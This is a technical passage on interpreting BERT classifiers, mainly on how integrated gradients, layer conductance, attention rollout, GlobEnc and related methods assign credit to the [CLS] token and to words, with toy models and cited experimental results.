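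Displays can also treat repeated words differently. In "I love you, I like you", the two occurrences of "you" score 0.386 and 0.340. A chart that adds them gives "you" 0.726, close to "love" at 0.779. A script that stores scores in a table with one entry per word may overwrite the first score for "you" with the second. Inseq avoids this by storing each token's position along with its text.

### Colours and hidden tokens

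The choice of colour scale can make the same scores look strong or weak. In Seldon's example, the largest magnitude in each text sets the range, so the strongest token always gets the deepest colour. Scores of 0.40 and 0.10 in one text get the same colours as scores of 0.04 and 0.01 in another. Inseq by default sets the range from the lowest and highest scores across all displayed texts. The second text would then look almost blank beside the first, and adding or removing a text could change the colours of the others.

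Lists of top words can be more misleading than colours. Captum's tutorial picks the five highest scores by signed value, so strong negative scores never appear. For the "disgust" scores in the README's emotion example, this rule would list "hated" (0.51) first and omit "frightening" (−0.81). Ranking by magnitude and printing the sign would include both.

That example also contains an empty-string token just before the end marker. It scores −0.43 for joy and −0.47 for surprise, where only "hated" has a larger magnitude. The README doesn't explain this token. A coloured display could show it as little more than a gap, though it accounts for about a fifth of the total squared score for each label.

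Some displays hide special tokens on purpose. Seldon's example pads every text to 256 tokens and cuts off the display at the first [PAD]. This loses nothing because the padding is the same in the text and the baseline, so it scores zero. But hiding a [CLS] token with a non-zero score removes part of the explanation, and the scores displayed for the other tokens depend on whether the script hides it before or after rescaling.

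With the raw scores used above, hiding [CLS] before rescaling leaves the words at 0.97 and 0.24, as if [CLS] had scored zero. Hiding it after rescaling leaves them at 0.78 and 0.20. In the second case, the magnitude of the hidden score can be recovered, but not its sign. The squares of the unrounded word scores add up to 0.654 instead of 1, so the rescaled [CLS] score must have had a magnitude of 0.59. If the script hid [CLS] before rescaling, only the raw attributions can show how large its score was.

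## Scores placed on the [CLS] token itself

If the baseline replaces [CLS], a script can give that token one of the largest scores in the text. The score's meaning depends on the layer at which the script computed it, although a display labels it "[CLS]" either way. At the embedding layer, the [CLS] vector is the same for every text, but in deeper layers it contains information from the surrounding words.

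In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) trained small networks to pick out vectors in a BERT sentiment classifier that they could replace with a learned filler while keeping the output almost the same. [CLS] and [SEP] were dispensable as input tokens, but the vectors at their positions were the most important ones in the hidden layers. Their explanation is that BERT can infer the two markers in other layers but uses their positions heavily in its computation, probably to collect information from the sentence.

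### Credit for a token that never changes

A token with a constant vector can still receive a nonzero score if the model combines it with something that varies. In the toy model $F = c \times w$ from the comparison of baselines, $c$ stands for [CLS] and $w$ for a word. When both equal 1, a baseline of $(c, w) = (1, 0)$ gives the word a score of 1 and [CLS] a score of 0, while a baseline of $(0, 0)$ gives each a score of 0.5.

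Now suppose that another text has a negative word there, with $w = -1$, while $c$ is still 1:

| Baseline | [CLS], $w = 1$ | Word, $w = 1$ | [CLS], $w = -1$ | Word, $w = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps [CLS], removes the word | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Removes both | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Removes [CLS], keeps the word | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

With a baseline that removes both, the [CLS] score changes sign from one text to the other, although [CLS] itself is identical. In BERT too, if two texts have the same vector at [CLS] and the same baseline vector there, any difference between their [CLS] scores must come from the averaged gradients, which depend on the other tokens. A score of −0.5 at [CLS] therefore doesn't mean the token has negative sentiment.

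If the model added the two values instead of multiplying them, [CLS] would score 1 in every text under the $(0, 0)$ baseline. Scoring a few dozen texts with the same baseline can distinguish the two cases. A [CLS] score that hardly changes across texts behaves like a constant added to the output, while one that varies includes part of the credit for the words.

Leaving [CLS] out of the display doesn't return its credit to the right words. Suppose a model computes $F = c \times w_1 + w_2$, where $c$ represents [CLS], $w_1$ and $w_2$ represent two words, and all three values are 1. Against a baseline of zeros, [CLS] and the first word score 0.5 each and the second word scores 1. A reader who sees only the words will conclude that the second matters twice as much as the first. If the baseline instead keeps [CLS] at 1, both words score 1. No single rescaling of the displayed scores can make them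 equal, because only the first word shared its credit with [CLS]. Someone who wants to compare words should keep [CLS] in the baseline and recalculate the scores.

### Why [CLS] takes everything after the last layer

At the other end of the network, the distribution of credit follows from the architecture alone. The classification head reads only the final [CLS] vector. Let $h_t$ be the vector at position $t$ after the last layer, with [CLS] at position 0, and let $g$ be everything that comes afterwards. The output is then

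$$F = g(h_0)$$

For any other position $t \neq 0$, changing a number in $h_t$ cannot change $F$, so the gradient is zero at every point on the path. Integrated gradients gives that position

$$s_t = \sum_d (h_{t,d} - h'_{t,d}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_{t,d}}\, d\alpha = \sum_d (h_{t,d} - h'_{t,d}) \times 0 = 0$$

Completeness then fixes the remaining score:

$$s_0 = F(x) - F(x')$$

The proof holds for every text, every baseline and every class, and for logits as well as probabilities. If the "positive" logit is 3 on the text and −0.2 on the baseline, [CLS] scores 3.2 and "love" scores 0. Because only [CLS] has a nonzero score, rescaling the scores to unit length always makes its score 1 or −1.

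The result does not extend to the vectors that enter the last layer. Attention in that layer still draws on every position, so "love" can have a non-zero score there. According to Captum's *Layer Attribution* page, its layer methods score a layer's output unless the user turns on `attribute_to_layer_input`. Two scripts that score BERT's twelfth layer can therefore disagree, because the one that scores the output will put everything on [CLS] while the one that scores the input spreads the scores over the sentence.

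Layer conductance gives the same result after the last layer. It lets the hidden vectors move as they naturally would while the input goes from baseline to text, and multiplies each gradient by that movement:

$$C_t = \sum_d \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_{t,d}}\,\frac{\partial h_{t,d}}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha$$

The first factor is still zero everywhere except at [CLS].

The question-answering model in Captum's BERT tutorial has a different head, which computes a separate start logit from each position's final vector. After the last layer, all the credit for the start logit of "to" should therefore go to "to" and none to [CLS]. Yet the tutorial reports remarkably high conductance at "em" in the last three layers, although the predicted answer starts at "to". This is probably because the code picks the highest logit afresh at each point on the path, as described earlier. Credit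 can appear at "em" after the last layer only if "em" had the highest start logit at some points on the path.

### What a position means in the middle layers

Between the embeddings and the final layer, a token label identifies a vector's position, but the information in that vector may have come from another position. Suppose a classifier has two layers. The first copies the value of "love" to the position of the comma, and the second copies it from there to [CLS]. If "love" causes the whole change in output, it gets all the credit at the embedding layer, the comma gets it after the first layer, and [CLS] gets it after the second. All three sets of scores are correct for the vectors they refer to, but a heat map of the middle set would highlight the comma as the reason for a positive classification.

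Real BERT layers mix information less cleanly. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each hidden vector in pretrained BERT-base, using 408 examples (21,723 tokens) from a collection of paraphrases. A token's contribution to the vector at its own position fell steadily with depth, though it usually remained the largest single contribution. Most of the contribution from other tokens came from nearby ones. The token at a given position is therefore often the best single label for a middle-layer score there, but the other tokens together may contribute more to the vector being scored.

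Brunner and colleagues also trained a function to recover the original token from a hidden vector, which mostly worked, though less reliably in later layers. Being able to recover the token doesn't make the vector's score a score for that word, because a vector can contain enough information to identify "film" and still affect the label through information from the "awful" beside it.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that adds four numbers, 3, 4, 5 and 2, through two hidden units. One unit computes 3 + 4 and the other computes 5 + 2. Integrated gradients gives each unit a score of 7, half of the output of 14, so the scores don't show that the units depend on different inputs. Similarly, a score of 7 at [CLS] in a middle layer wouldn't show which words contributed to it.

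Hou and Castanon (2023), in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, accept that scores correspond to input tokens only at the embedding layer's output and that a single transformer layer breaks the correspondence. They still prefer later layers, because these contain more task-relevant information and less general information about language. This choice is reasonable if a further step translates the hidden vectors back into words. Without that step, cautious wording helps, as in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), which applies Captum's layer conductance to models that predict the next word and describes its scores as the importance of the "slot" that a token occupies at a layer.

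### Models that average all positions

Some classifiers average the final vectors instead of reading [CLS] alone. If such a model has $n$ positions and a logit with weights $v$, then

$$z = v \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_t h_t + b, \qquad s_t = \frac{1}{n}\, v \cdot (h_t - h'_t)$$

All nine positions in the example sentence can now have a non-zero score after the last layer, so the architecture doesn't force the credit onto [CLS]. However, the other eight vectors still mix information from across the sentence, so the score at "love" is still a score for that position rather than for the word itself.

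*Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) trains a separate classifier on the averaged token vectors of each BERT layer. It leaves [CLS] and padding out of the average, so their scores at that layer's output are always zero. That zero is as uninformative as the 100 percent score for [CLS] in a standard classifier, because both follow from the choice of head. The study's scores therefore indicate what a classifier could use at that layer, whereas attribution through the rest of the network indicates what the original classifier used.

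Pooling over layers can also keep the scores from adding up to $F(x) - F(x')$. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) proposes several replacements for the standard head, including one that pools the [CLS] vectors of the last few layers, so the earlier vectors reach the head without passing through the last layer. A script that scores only the last layer moves that layer's vectors from baseline to text but leaves the earlier [CLS] vectors at their real values. More integration steps won't fix any resulting mismatch.

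### How much credit [CLS] has at each layer

In a standard classifier, the [CLS] share at layer $\ell$ has a simple definition:

$$r_\ell = \frac{s_0^{(\ell)}}{F(x) - F(x')}$$

If both runs use the same attention mask, the denominator is the same at every layer, so the shares are comparable. The share is 0 at the embedding layer if the baseline keeps [CLS], and 1 after the last layer. In between, it doesn't have to rise steadily, and it can exceed 1 or fall below 0 because positive and negative scores at other positions may cancel.

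*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* applies integrated gradients with a zero baseline to a BERT model that judges the logical relation between two sentences. The paper notes in an appendix that later layers "tend to concentrate importance onto the [CLS] token", because the classification head uses it. It therefore reports scores only for the first layer and gives no percentages for the others.

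On the validation set of their sentiment task, De Cao and colleagues' own masking method ranked the final [CLS] vector first in 99 percent of cases, compared with 71 percent for an earlier method based on adding noise. By the proof above, only the final [CLS] vector can affect this classifier's output, so a perfect method would rank it first whenever the output differs from the baseline's. The earlier method was therefore wrong in the other 29 percent of cases. Integrated gradients would pass this test automatically, so passing is little evidence that its scores in other layers are right.

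Their results for the layers below are harder to convert into a [CLS] share. In one example sentence, the vectors at [SEP] mattered more than those at [CLS], and near the top the classifier needed almost none of the word positions. Information may therefore gather at [SEP] before it reaches [CLS]. The [CLS] share would then stay low even though the words had already lost their importance. In question answering, where the head reads every position, the separators mattered in every layer except the last.

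### Two layer-wise methods from 2026

Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, treat a high [CLS] score as a fault to correct. In their example, "This movie was absolutely amazing", ordinary integrated gradients "overemphasizes" [CLS] and gives "this" and "movie" moderate negative scores. Their alternative, context-aware layer-wise integrated gradients, computes integrated gradients at every BERT layer and sums each position's attributions. It then combines these sums with the gradients of the attention weights, which measure how the output would change if one position attended more to another.

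BERT runs several attention calculations side by side in each layer, called attention heads. With $H$ heads, the matrix for layer $b$ under the setting used in all the experiments is

$$\bar A^{(b)} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\left(\nabla A^{(b,i)} \odot \mathrm{Norm}(R^{(b)})\right) + I$$

Here $R^{(b)}$ contains the layer's scores, $\nabla A^{(b,i)}$ contains the attention gradients of head $i$, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which lets each position pass on its own information. Multiplying the matrices of successive layers gives a final score for each token's influence. Because of the rescaling and multiplication, these scores no longer have to add up to the change in output.

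A simpler explanation for the high [CLS] score is the baseline. Mersha and Kalita start the path from zero vectors, which remove [CLS] along with the words, so [CLS] can receive credit just as $c$ does in the toy model. Keeping [CLS] in the baseline would have set its score to zero without any new method. They don't report that comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement in their example comes from the attention gradients.

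For the version of the method that uses only the last layer, the paper describes that layer's vectors both as the layer's input and as its output. If they are the output, integrated gradients gives every word a score of exactly zero, yet the published example has high scores for "absolutely" and "amazing". Either the calculation used the input, or the word scores come from the rescaling and the attention gradients. According to the paper, the code will be released on acceptance, which would show which explanation is correct.

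Mersha and Kalita tested the method on film reviews, newsgroup posts and Amharic hate speech, repeating each experiment ten times. On film reviews, its top-ranked tokens overlapped more with the words human annotators had marked than competing methods' tokens did, though the results appear only as a chart. This test measures plausibility, and annotators can't mark [CLS] because it isn't in the review, so a method that ranks it highly can lose points even if the score is correct. The only table that shows how the model's output changes when its input is altered is for an image classifier. Adding the highest-scoring patches to a blurred image gave an average confidence of 0.617 with the new method and 0.473 with integrated gradients. Removing them from the original image, where lower confidence is better, gave 0.215 with the new method and 0.346 with integrated gradients.

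The layer-by-layer case study uses only the sentence about the amazing movie. Relevance rises at layer 4, reaches a local peak at layer 8, dips at layer 10 and is highest at layer 12, while average attention to [CLS] stays fairly stable. This suggests that attention weights alone wouldn't show when the decision reaches [CLS], but the study doesn't plot the [CLS] score. It also estimates each layer's contribution to the label by multiplying that layer's vectors by the final classification weights, which fine-tuning fitted only to vectors from the last layer. The stated limits include a fusion setting that users must tune by hand and a lack of tests on left-to-right models. The method needs roughly one full set of integrated gradients per layer, or about 600 gradient calculations for 12 layers and 50 steps.

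Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, study a narrower step, the flow of information between positions inside one layer. They use pretrained BERT-base without a classifier, so their scores don't concern any label. For each position $j$, the output that they explain is the distance its next vector moves from the baseline:

$$\mathcal{L}_j(a) = \left\lVert z_j^{(\ell+1)}(a) - z_j^{(\ell+1)}(0) \right\rVert_2$$

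Here $a$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real vectors. For the [CLS] position, the method scores how much each position in the layer below contributed to the new [CLS] vector. The scores are based on distance, which has no direction, so they can't show whether "awful" pushed [CLS] towards "negative" or "positive".

Suzuki and colleagues checked whether scores for the two parts of a layer, attention and the small network that follows it, combine to match scores for the layer as a whole. They used 32 steps and 1,700 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English text. Both sets of scores sum to 1 for each position, and the table gives the smallest average distance between them for each whole-layer baseline:

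| Baseline for the whole layer | Smallest average distance |
|---|---|
| Zero vectors | 0.769 |
| Every position set to the target position's vector | 0.214 |
| The same, with the target's own contribution estimated separately | 0.784 |

For scale, moving 15 percent of the credit from one token to another produces a distance of about 0.21, and moving 54 percent produces about 0.77. Suzuki and colleagues warn against ranking the three rows against each other, because each baseline also changes the reference scores. Still, the pattern suggests that the agreement depends on one term, the target's contribution to itself. In the second row, the baseline already contains the target's own vector, so this contribution is zero by construction in both calculations. The agreement disappears once an estimate of the contribution is included again.

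A probable cause is the shortcut in every BERT layer that adds a position's old vector to its new one. The whole-layer calculation includes this shortcut, while the two-part calculation holds it fixed. For [CLS], the two-part scores therefore describe what came from other positions through attention, but not how much of the vector was kept from the layer below. Suzuki and colleagues mention other limits, including that they tested only one model on one set of sentences. Their account of local mixing in early layers and sentence-wide mixing in late ones rests on a single example that they didn't quantify.

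### Reading a [CLS] score

A high [CLS] score at the embedding layer doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier ignores the words and falls back on a default label. The toy model outputs 0 when $w = 0$, so it has no default preference, yet [CLS] scores 0.5 when the word is present. A better test is to run the classifier on a text that contains only [CLS] and [SEP]. If it returns "positive" with probability 0.9, the model leans positive without any words, whatever score [CLS] gets in a real sentence.

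The [CLS] score on the last layer's output doesn't help explain a label, but it can be used to check the code. A standard BERT classifier reads only the [CLS] position of that output, so every other position must score exactly zero. If a word such as "love" gets a nonzero score, the script has scored the layer's input, attached the wrong head or mixed up its positions. The [CLS] score should also match the change in the model's output from the baseline, up to the convergence delta.

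In the middle layers, the [CLS] share can help to locate where the decision gathers. If the share were 0.2 after layer 6 and 0.9 after layer 9 in most texts, layers 7 to 9 would be the natural place to look for the transfer from words to [CLS]. *IG-Lens* (2026) takes a related approach to left-to-right models. It applies the model's final output step to one position's vector after successive layers and credits each layer with the change in probability. For a stretch of the path between two layers' vectors, $h_{j-1}$ and $h_j$, the integral is just

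$$\int_0^1 \nabla f\big(h_{j-1} + a(h_j - h_{j-1})\big)\cdot(h_j - h_{j-1})\,da = f(h_j) - f(h_{j-1})$$

so the layer scores add up to the total change. Someone could do the same with BERT's classification head and the [CLS] vector, without calculating any gradients. The weakness is that the head learned to read only final vectors, so a low probability after layer 6 might mean that the information is absent or that the head can't yet use it.

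The [CLS] share has a different weakness because it splits credit between tokens that hold the same information. Suppose that after layer 8, [CLS] and [SEP] each contain everything needed for the label, and later layers need only one of them. Integrated gradients may give each a share of 0.5, as it did with "love" and "like" in the earlier example of redundant words, although [CLS] alone would be enough. A more direct test of whether [CLS] is enough would be to copy its vector from a negative review into the same layer while the model processes a positive one. If the label changes, the vector at that layer is enough to change the decision, though the test doesn't identify the words that put the information there.

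## Explanations that follow what the [CLS] vector collects

The classification head reads only the final [CLS] vector, so one way to explain a label is to find the words that contributed to that vector. Most methods of this kind start from attention weights, which BERT computes anyway. They need no baseline, so the choice between [PAD] and [UNK] can't make their scores differ. But many of them don't use the classification head, so they give the same scores whichever label it returns.

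### Attention from [CLS] in the last layer

In every layer, each attention head assigns a weight $\alpha_{ij}$ to each pair of positions, which sets how much position $i$ draws on position $j$. The weights from one position are positive and add up to 1. The simplest method takes the weights from [CLS], at position 0, to every other position in the last layer and averages them over the $H$ heads:

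$$a_j = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha^{(h)}_{0j}$$

Bhan, Achache and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol*, call this CLS-A, short for classification-attention. Its scores are never negative, so it can't show that "dull" counted against a positive label.

In a test of CLS-A, 100 employees of a data science consulting firm each labelled 100 film texts. Some words were shaded blue, based on CLS-A, chance, LIME or SHAP. LIME and SHAP are popular methods that score words by running the model on altered texts. When telling action films from dramas, people took 10.85 seconds per text with CLS-A and 12.28 with random shading, and got 85.9 percent right instead of 83.0. They were also slightly faster with CLS-A on sentiment. On horror and comedy, CLS-A was the slowest of the four, at 9.13 seconds against 8.79 for random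 shading.

The experiment measures how much the shading helps a person find the right label. Bhan and colleagues used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, so a method could do well by shading words that suggest the right label, even if the classifier had relied on other words.

### What an attention weight multiplies

An attention weight is only half of what a position contributes. Ignoring constants, the output of one head at position $i$ is

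$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $f$ is a learned transformation. A weight of 0.6 on a transformed vector of length 0.5 adds a vector of length 0.3. A weight of 0.2 on one of length 4 adds a vector of length 0.8, so the position with the smaller weight contributes more.

This matters most for special tokens. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) recorded attention in pretrained BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to [SEP]. If attention were spread evenly, a token that occurs twice in a 128-token passage would get about 1/64.

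Clark and colleagues speculated that attention to [SEP] is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function doesn't apply. In one head, for instance, the objects of verbs attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Another explanation is that [SEP] gathers information about its passage for other positions to read, but the [SEP] positions put more than 90 percent of their attention on [SEP] tokens, which leaves little for the passage's other tokens.

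To test this, they computed the gradient of BERT's error in predicting masked words with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, the gradients for attention to [SEP] were very small, so slightly more or less attention to it would hardly have changed the predictions.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) explains how a large weight can have so little effect. It proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\rVert$, and applies this measure to 992 of the Wikipedia sequences. For [SEP], the rank correlation between the weight and the length of the transformed vector $f(x_j)$ was −0.69, so the largest weights tended to fall on the shortest vectors. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and close to zero for other tokens. Common words also had shorter transformed vectors than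 rare ones, though their weights were no smaller.

These results support the no-op account for pretrained BERT. They don't settle what [SEP] does in a fine-tuned classifier, where De Cao and colleagues found through masking experiments that the vectors at [SEP] mattered a good deal. Both findings can be right, because a small gradient shows only that small changes in a weight have little effect, whereas De Cao and colleagues replaced whole vectors and used a model trained for a different task.

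Clark and colleagues also found that attention from [CLS] was very broad in the last layer, with an average entropy of 3.89 nats, equivalent to an even spread over about 49 tokens. If fine-tuning leaves this pattern in place, CLS-A will give many words small and similar scores, and the ranking of those words won't mean much.

Brunner and colleagues also object that different weights can produce the same output. If two positions have identical transformed vectors, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give the same result as 0.2 and 0.8, so ranking the positions by weight is arbitrary. Each head in BERT-base works with vectors of 64 numbers. Once a text has more than about 64 tokens, some transformed vectors must be combinations of others, and infinitely many sets of weights give the same output.

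Their remedy, effective attention, removes the part of the weights that has no influence on the output. In the two-position example, it gives each position 0.5. On Wikipedia passages, it removed the peak of attention to [SEP] in the middle layers. It normally changes nothing for texts shorter than 64 tokens, so it wouldn't alter the scores for "I love you, I like you".

### Positions that are already mixed

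Even a perfect account of the last layer would score the wrong things, because that layer reads vectors that eleven earlier layers have already mixed. Brunner and colleagues measured the mixing with hidden token attribution. For the vector $h_j^{(\ell)}$ at position $j$ after layer $\ell$, the share of input token $i$ is

$$c^{(\ell)}_{ij} = \frac{\left\lVert \partial h_j^{(\ell)} / \partial x_i \right\rVert}{\sum_k \left\lVert \partial h_j^{(\ell)} / \partial x_k \right\rVert}$$

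The numerator measures how strongly the hidden vector responds to small changes in the token's input vector, and the denominator makes the shares add up to 1.

At the median, a token contributed 30.6 percent of the vector at its own position after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the twelfth. So typically between 11 and 14 percent of the vector that the last layer reads at "love" would come from "love" itself. These texts averaged 58 tokens, so the share is probably higher in a nine-token sentence. CLS-A would still attribute to "love" everything that [CLS] takes from that position.

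The same method shows what [CLS] collects. On pairs of sentences, most of the contribution came from tokens around the [SEP] between them, especially those just before and just after it. Brunner and colleagues connect this with pretraining, in which BERT used [CLS] to judge whether one sentence followed another. They hadn't fine-tuned the model, so the pattern doesn't explain a label, and [CLS] in a sentiment classifier may well collect something else. The method uses only the size of each gradient, so the shares have no sign.

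### Attention rollout

Attention rollout tries to undo the mixing by following attention back through all the layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, start from the attention matrix $W^{(\ell)}$ of each layer, averaged over heads. They then allow for the shortcut that adds each position's old vector to its new one:

$$A^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,W^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde A^{(\ell)} = A^{(\ell)}\tilde A^{(\ell-1)}$$

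The identity matrix $I$ represents the shortcut. Multiplying the matrices sums over every route from an input token to a later position, and the [CLS] row of the final product contains the token scores.

In the earlier two-layer example, "love" reaches [CLS] by way of the comma's position, and attention from [CLS] in the last layer goes entirely to the comma. Under rollout, the comma's position after layer 1 counts as half comma and half "love", and [CLS] after layer 2 counts as half [CLS] and half the comma's position. The scores are therefore 0.5 for [CLS], 0.25 for "love" and 0.25 for the comma. "Love" now gets some credit, but it should get all of it. The error comes from assuming that every position keeps half of its old content in every layer.

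Rollout also ignores the transformations that the vectors go through. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words such as "influence" only for what the rollout matrices encode, not for how the hidden vectors change.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer network that predicts from [CLS] whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with [UNK], recorded the effect on the probability of the right answer, and compared the resulting ranking of tokens with the ranking by attention score. The average rank correlation was 0.71 for rollout, much higher than the 0.29 for last-layer attention. But plain attention from the first layer, where little mixing has happened, reached 0.69.

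On a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, the gain nearly disappeared. Across 100 texts, the average correlation with input gradients was 0.09 for last-layer attention and 0.13 for rollout. It was 0.14 for attention flow, a variant that limits each path by its smallest attention weight instead of multiplying the weights. With correlations this low and a spread of about 0.2 between texts, none of the three methods is a good predictor of which tokens the gradients mark as important in that classifier.

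### GlobEnc

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, keep the multiplication across layers but replace the attention matrices with measured contributions. Within one layer, the part of position $i$ that comes from position $j$ starts as a sum over heads:

$$v_{ij} = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha^{(h)}_{ij}\, f^{(h)}(x_j) \;+\; \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } i=j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

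The second term is the actual shortcut, which takes the place of rollout's fixed half. Each BERT layer normalises its vectors twice, once after attention and once at the end. GlobEnc applies each normalisation to the separate parts:

$$v_{ij} \;\to\; \gamma \odot \frac{v_{ij} - \mu(v_{ij})}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the spread of the whole vector at position $i$, so every part is divided by the same number and the parts still add up to the whole, apart from a constant. GlobEnc then takes the length of each part, multiplies the resulting matrices across layers, and uses the [CLS] row of the product as the scores.

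To see which ingredients mattered, Modarressi and colleagues added them one at a time in fine-tuned BERT classifiers. They report the rank correlation with a gradient score for the correct class, which is the length of the gradient multiplied by the input vector:

| What the calculation includes | Sentiment | Logical relation | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
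| Weights and a fixed half (original rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Weighted vectors | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Weighted vectors and a fixed half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Weighted vectors and the actual shortcut | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from using vectors instead of weights and using the real shortcut. In the sixth row, adding the first normalisation made the scores useless until the second was added too, even though the first is a real part of the network. Modarressi and colleagues found that the two normalisations have unusually large learned weights that work in opposite directions, and suspect that their effects partly cancel.

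That is also a reason for caution about GlobEnc, which leaves out most of the feed-forward network between the two normalisations. The network's output doesn't divide neatly into one part per token, so GlobEnc counts only the network's effect on the spread $\sigma_i$. Including the network fully might raise or lower the correlations.

The reference in these tests is another attribution method, which uses a single gradient at the real text and so has the flat-spot defect that integrated gradients was designed to avoid. A correlation of 0.77 means that the two methods rank words similarly, but it doesn't show that either ranking is right. GlobEnc is fast, though. Computing maps for 256 texts with all the methods in the table took 5 seconds, while computing gradients between the hidden vectors of successive layers took about two hours.

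Rollout and GlobEnc take the attention weights as given and follow only what passes through them, so they miss a word's effect on the weights themselves. Suppose that "but" makes [CLS] attend to the second half of a review instead of the first. The vector at "but" might add almost nothing to [CLS], yet removing the word would change the label. Integrated gradients at the embedding layer can credit "but" for this, since the attention weights change along the integration path.

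### What entered [CLS] and what the head used

A word can contribute a great deal to the [CLS] vector and have no effect on the label. Suppose that the final [CLS] vector has only two numbers and is the sum of what three words add to it. The first number holds sentiment and the second holds topic. The classification head uses the weights (1, 0.5) for the "positive" logit and (−1, 0.5) for the "negative" one:

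| Word | Adds to [CLS] | Length | Positive logit | Negative logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| dull | (−1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| film | (0, 3) | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Total | (1, 3) | | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

The classifier returns "positive" with a probability of 0.88. A method based on length ranks "film" first, which is correct as a description of what entered the vector. But "film" raises both logits equally, as in the earlier example of logit scores, so it doesn't affect the label.

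Real classifiers can easily contain such unused information. BERT learned to collect many kinds of information in pretraining, and ordinary fine-tuning does little to keep information that the head doesn't use out of [CLS].

Swapping the head's two rows of weights would make the classifier return "negative" for this text, but CLS-A, rollout and GlobEnc would return exactly the same scores as before, because nothing below the head would have changed. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which applies rollout to image classifiers, likewise notes that rollout estimates contributions to [CLS] "regardless of which class logit is highest".

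Bringing in the label requires the gradient of a class score. If $v_j$ is what word $j$ adds to the final vector $C$, its effect on the logit of class $k$ is approximately

$$u_{jk} = v_j \cdot \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial C}$$

In the toy classifier, the gradient is the head's row of weights, and the formula gives the two logit columns exactly. In BERT, the formula is an approximation because normalisation and the feed-forward network come between the words' contributions and $C$.

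AttCAT (Qiang et al., 2022) applies a similar idea through the whole network. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) describes it as combining each block's attention weights with gradients for the input tokens, while also accounting for the shortcuts. The gradients make its scores specific to a class, so unlike rollout, it can separate "film" from "love" in a case like the one above. It doesn't need a baseline, but it has no completeness property to check its totals against, and its gradients can have the same flat-spot defect.

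### Learning the scores from people

The methods so far combine attention weights by a fixed rule. ExpNet, which Mihaila proposes, leaves BERT unchanged and learns the rule from words that people have marked as reasons for a label. For each token, it takes the attention weights from [CLS] to the token and from the token to [CLS] in each of the 12 heads of BERT-base's last layer, which gives 24 numbers. A small network with 16 hidden units turns these into a score between 0 and 1, and ExpNet highlights the tokens that score above 0.5.

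The data cover sentiment in film reviews, grammatical errors and hate speech. People had marked the reasons for the hate speech labels. For the other two tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked them in the training texts, and two people marked them in the test texts. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on the third, using only texts that BERT had classified correctly.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of highlighted words that people had marked (precision) with the share of marked words that the method highlighted (recall):

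| Method | Sentiment | Grammar | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| Best established method on each task | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| AttCAT | 0.280 | 0.345 | 0.340 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.342 | 0.345 |

ExpNet leads on every task, but part of its lead comes from how many words each method could highlight. The established methods had to highlight a fixed number of words, 15 for the grammar task. Many of the grammar sentences are so short that 15 words cover nearly everything, and the methods' recall was between 0.88 and 1. People had marked about a fifth of the words, so highlighting every word would score about 0.35. The grammar scores therefore give almost no evidence about which established method is better.

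On sentiment the imbalance was reversed. The fixed number was 3, while ExpNet highlighted nearly three times as many words as the best alternative, with lower precision (0.285 against 0.391) but much higher recall. A measure that uses only the ranking of words is fairer because it needs no cut-off. By that measure ExpNet was still best on sentiment, but some gradient methods were slightly ahead on the other two tasks.

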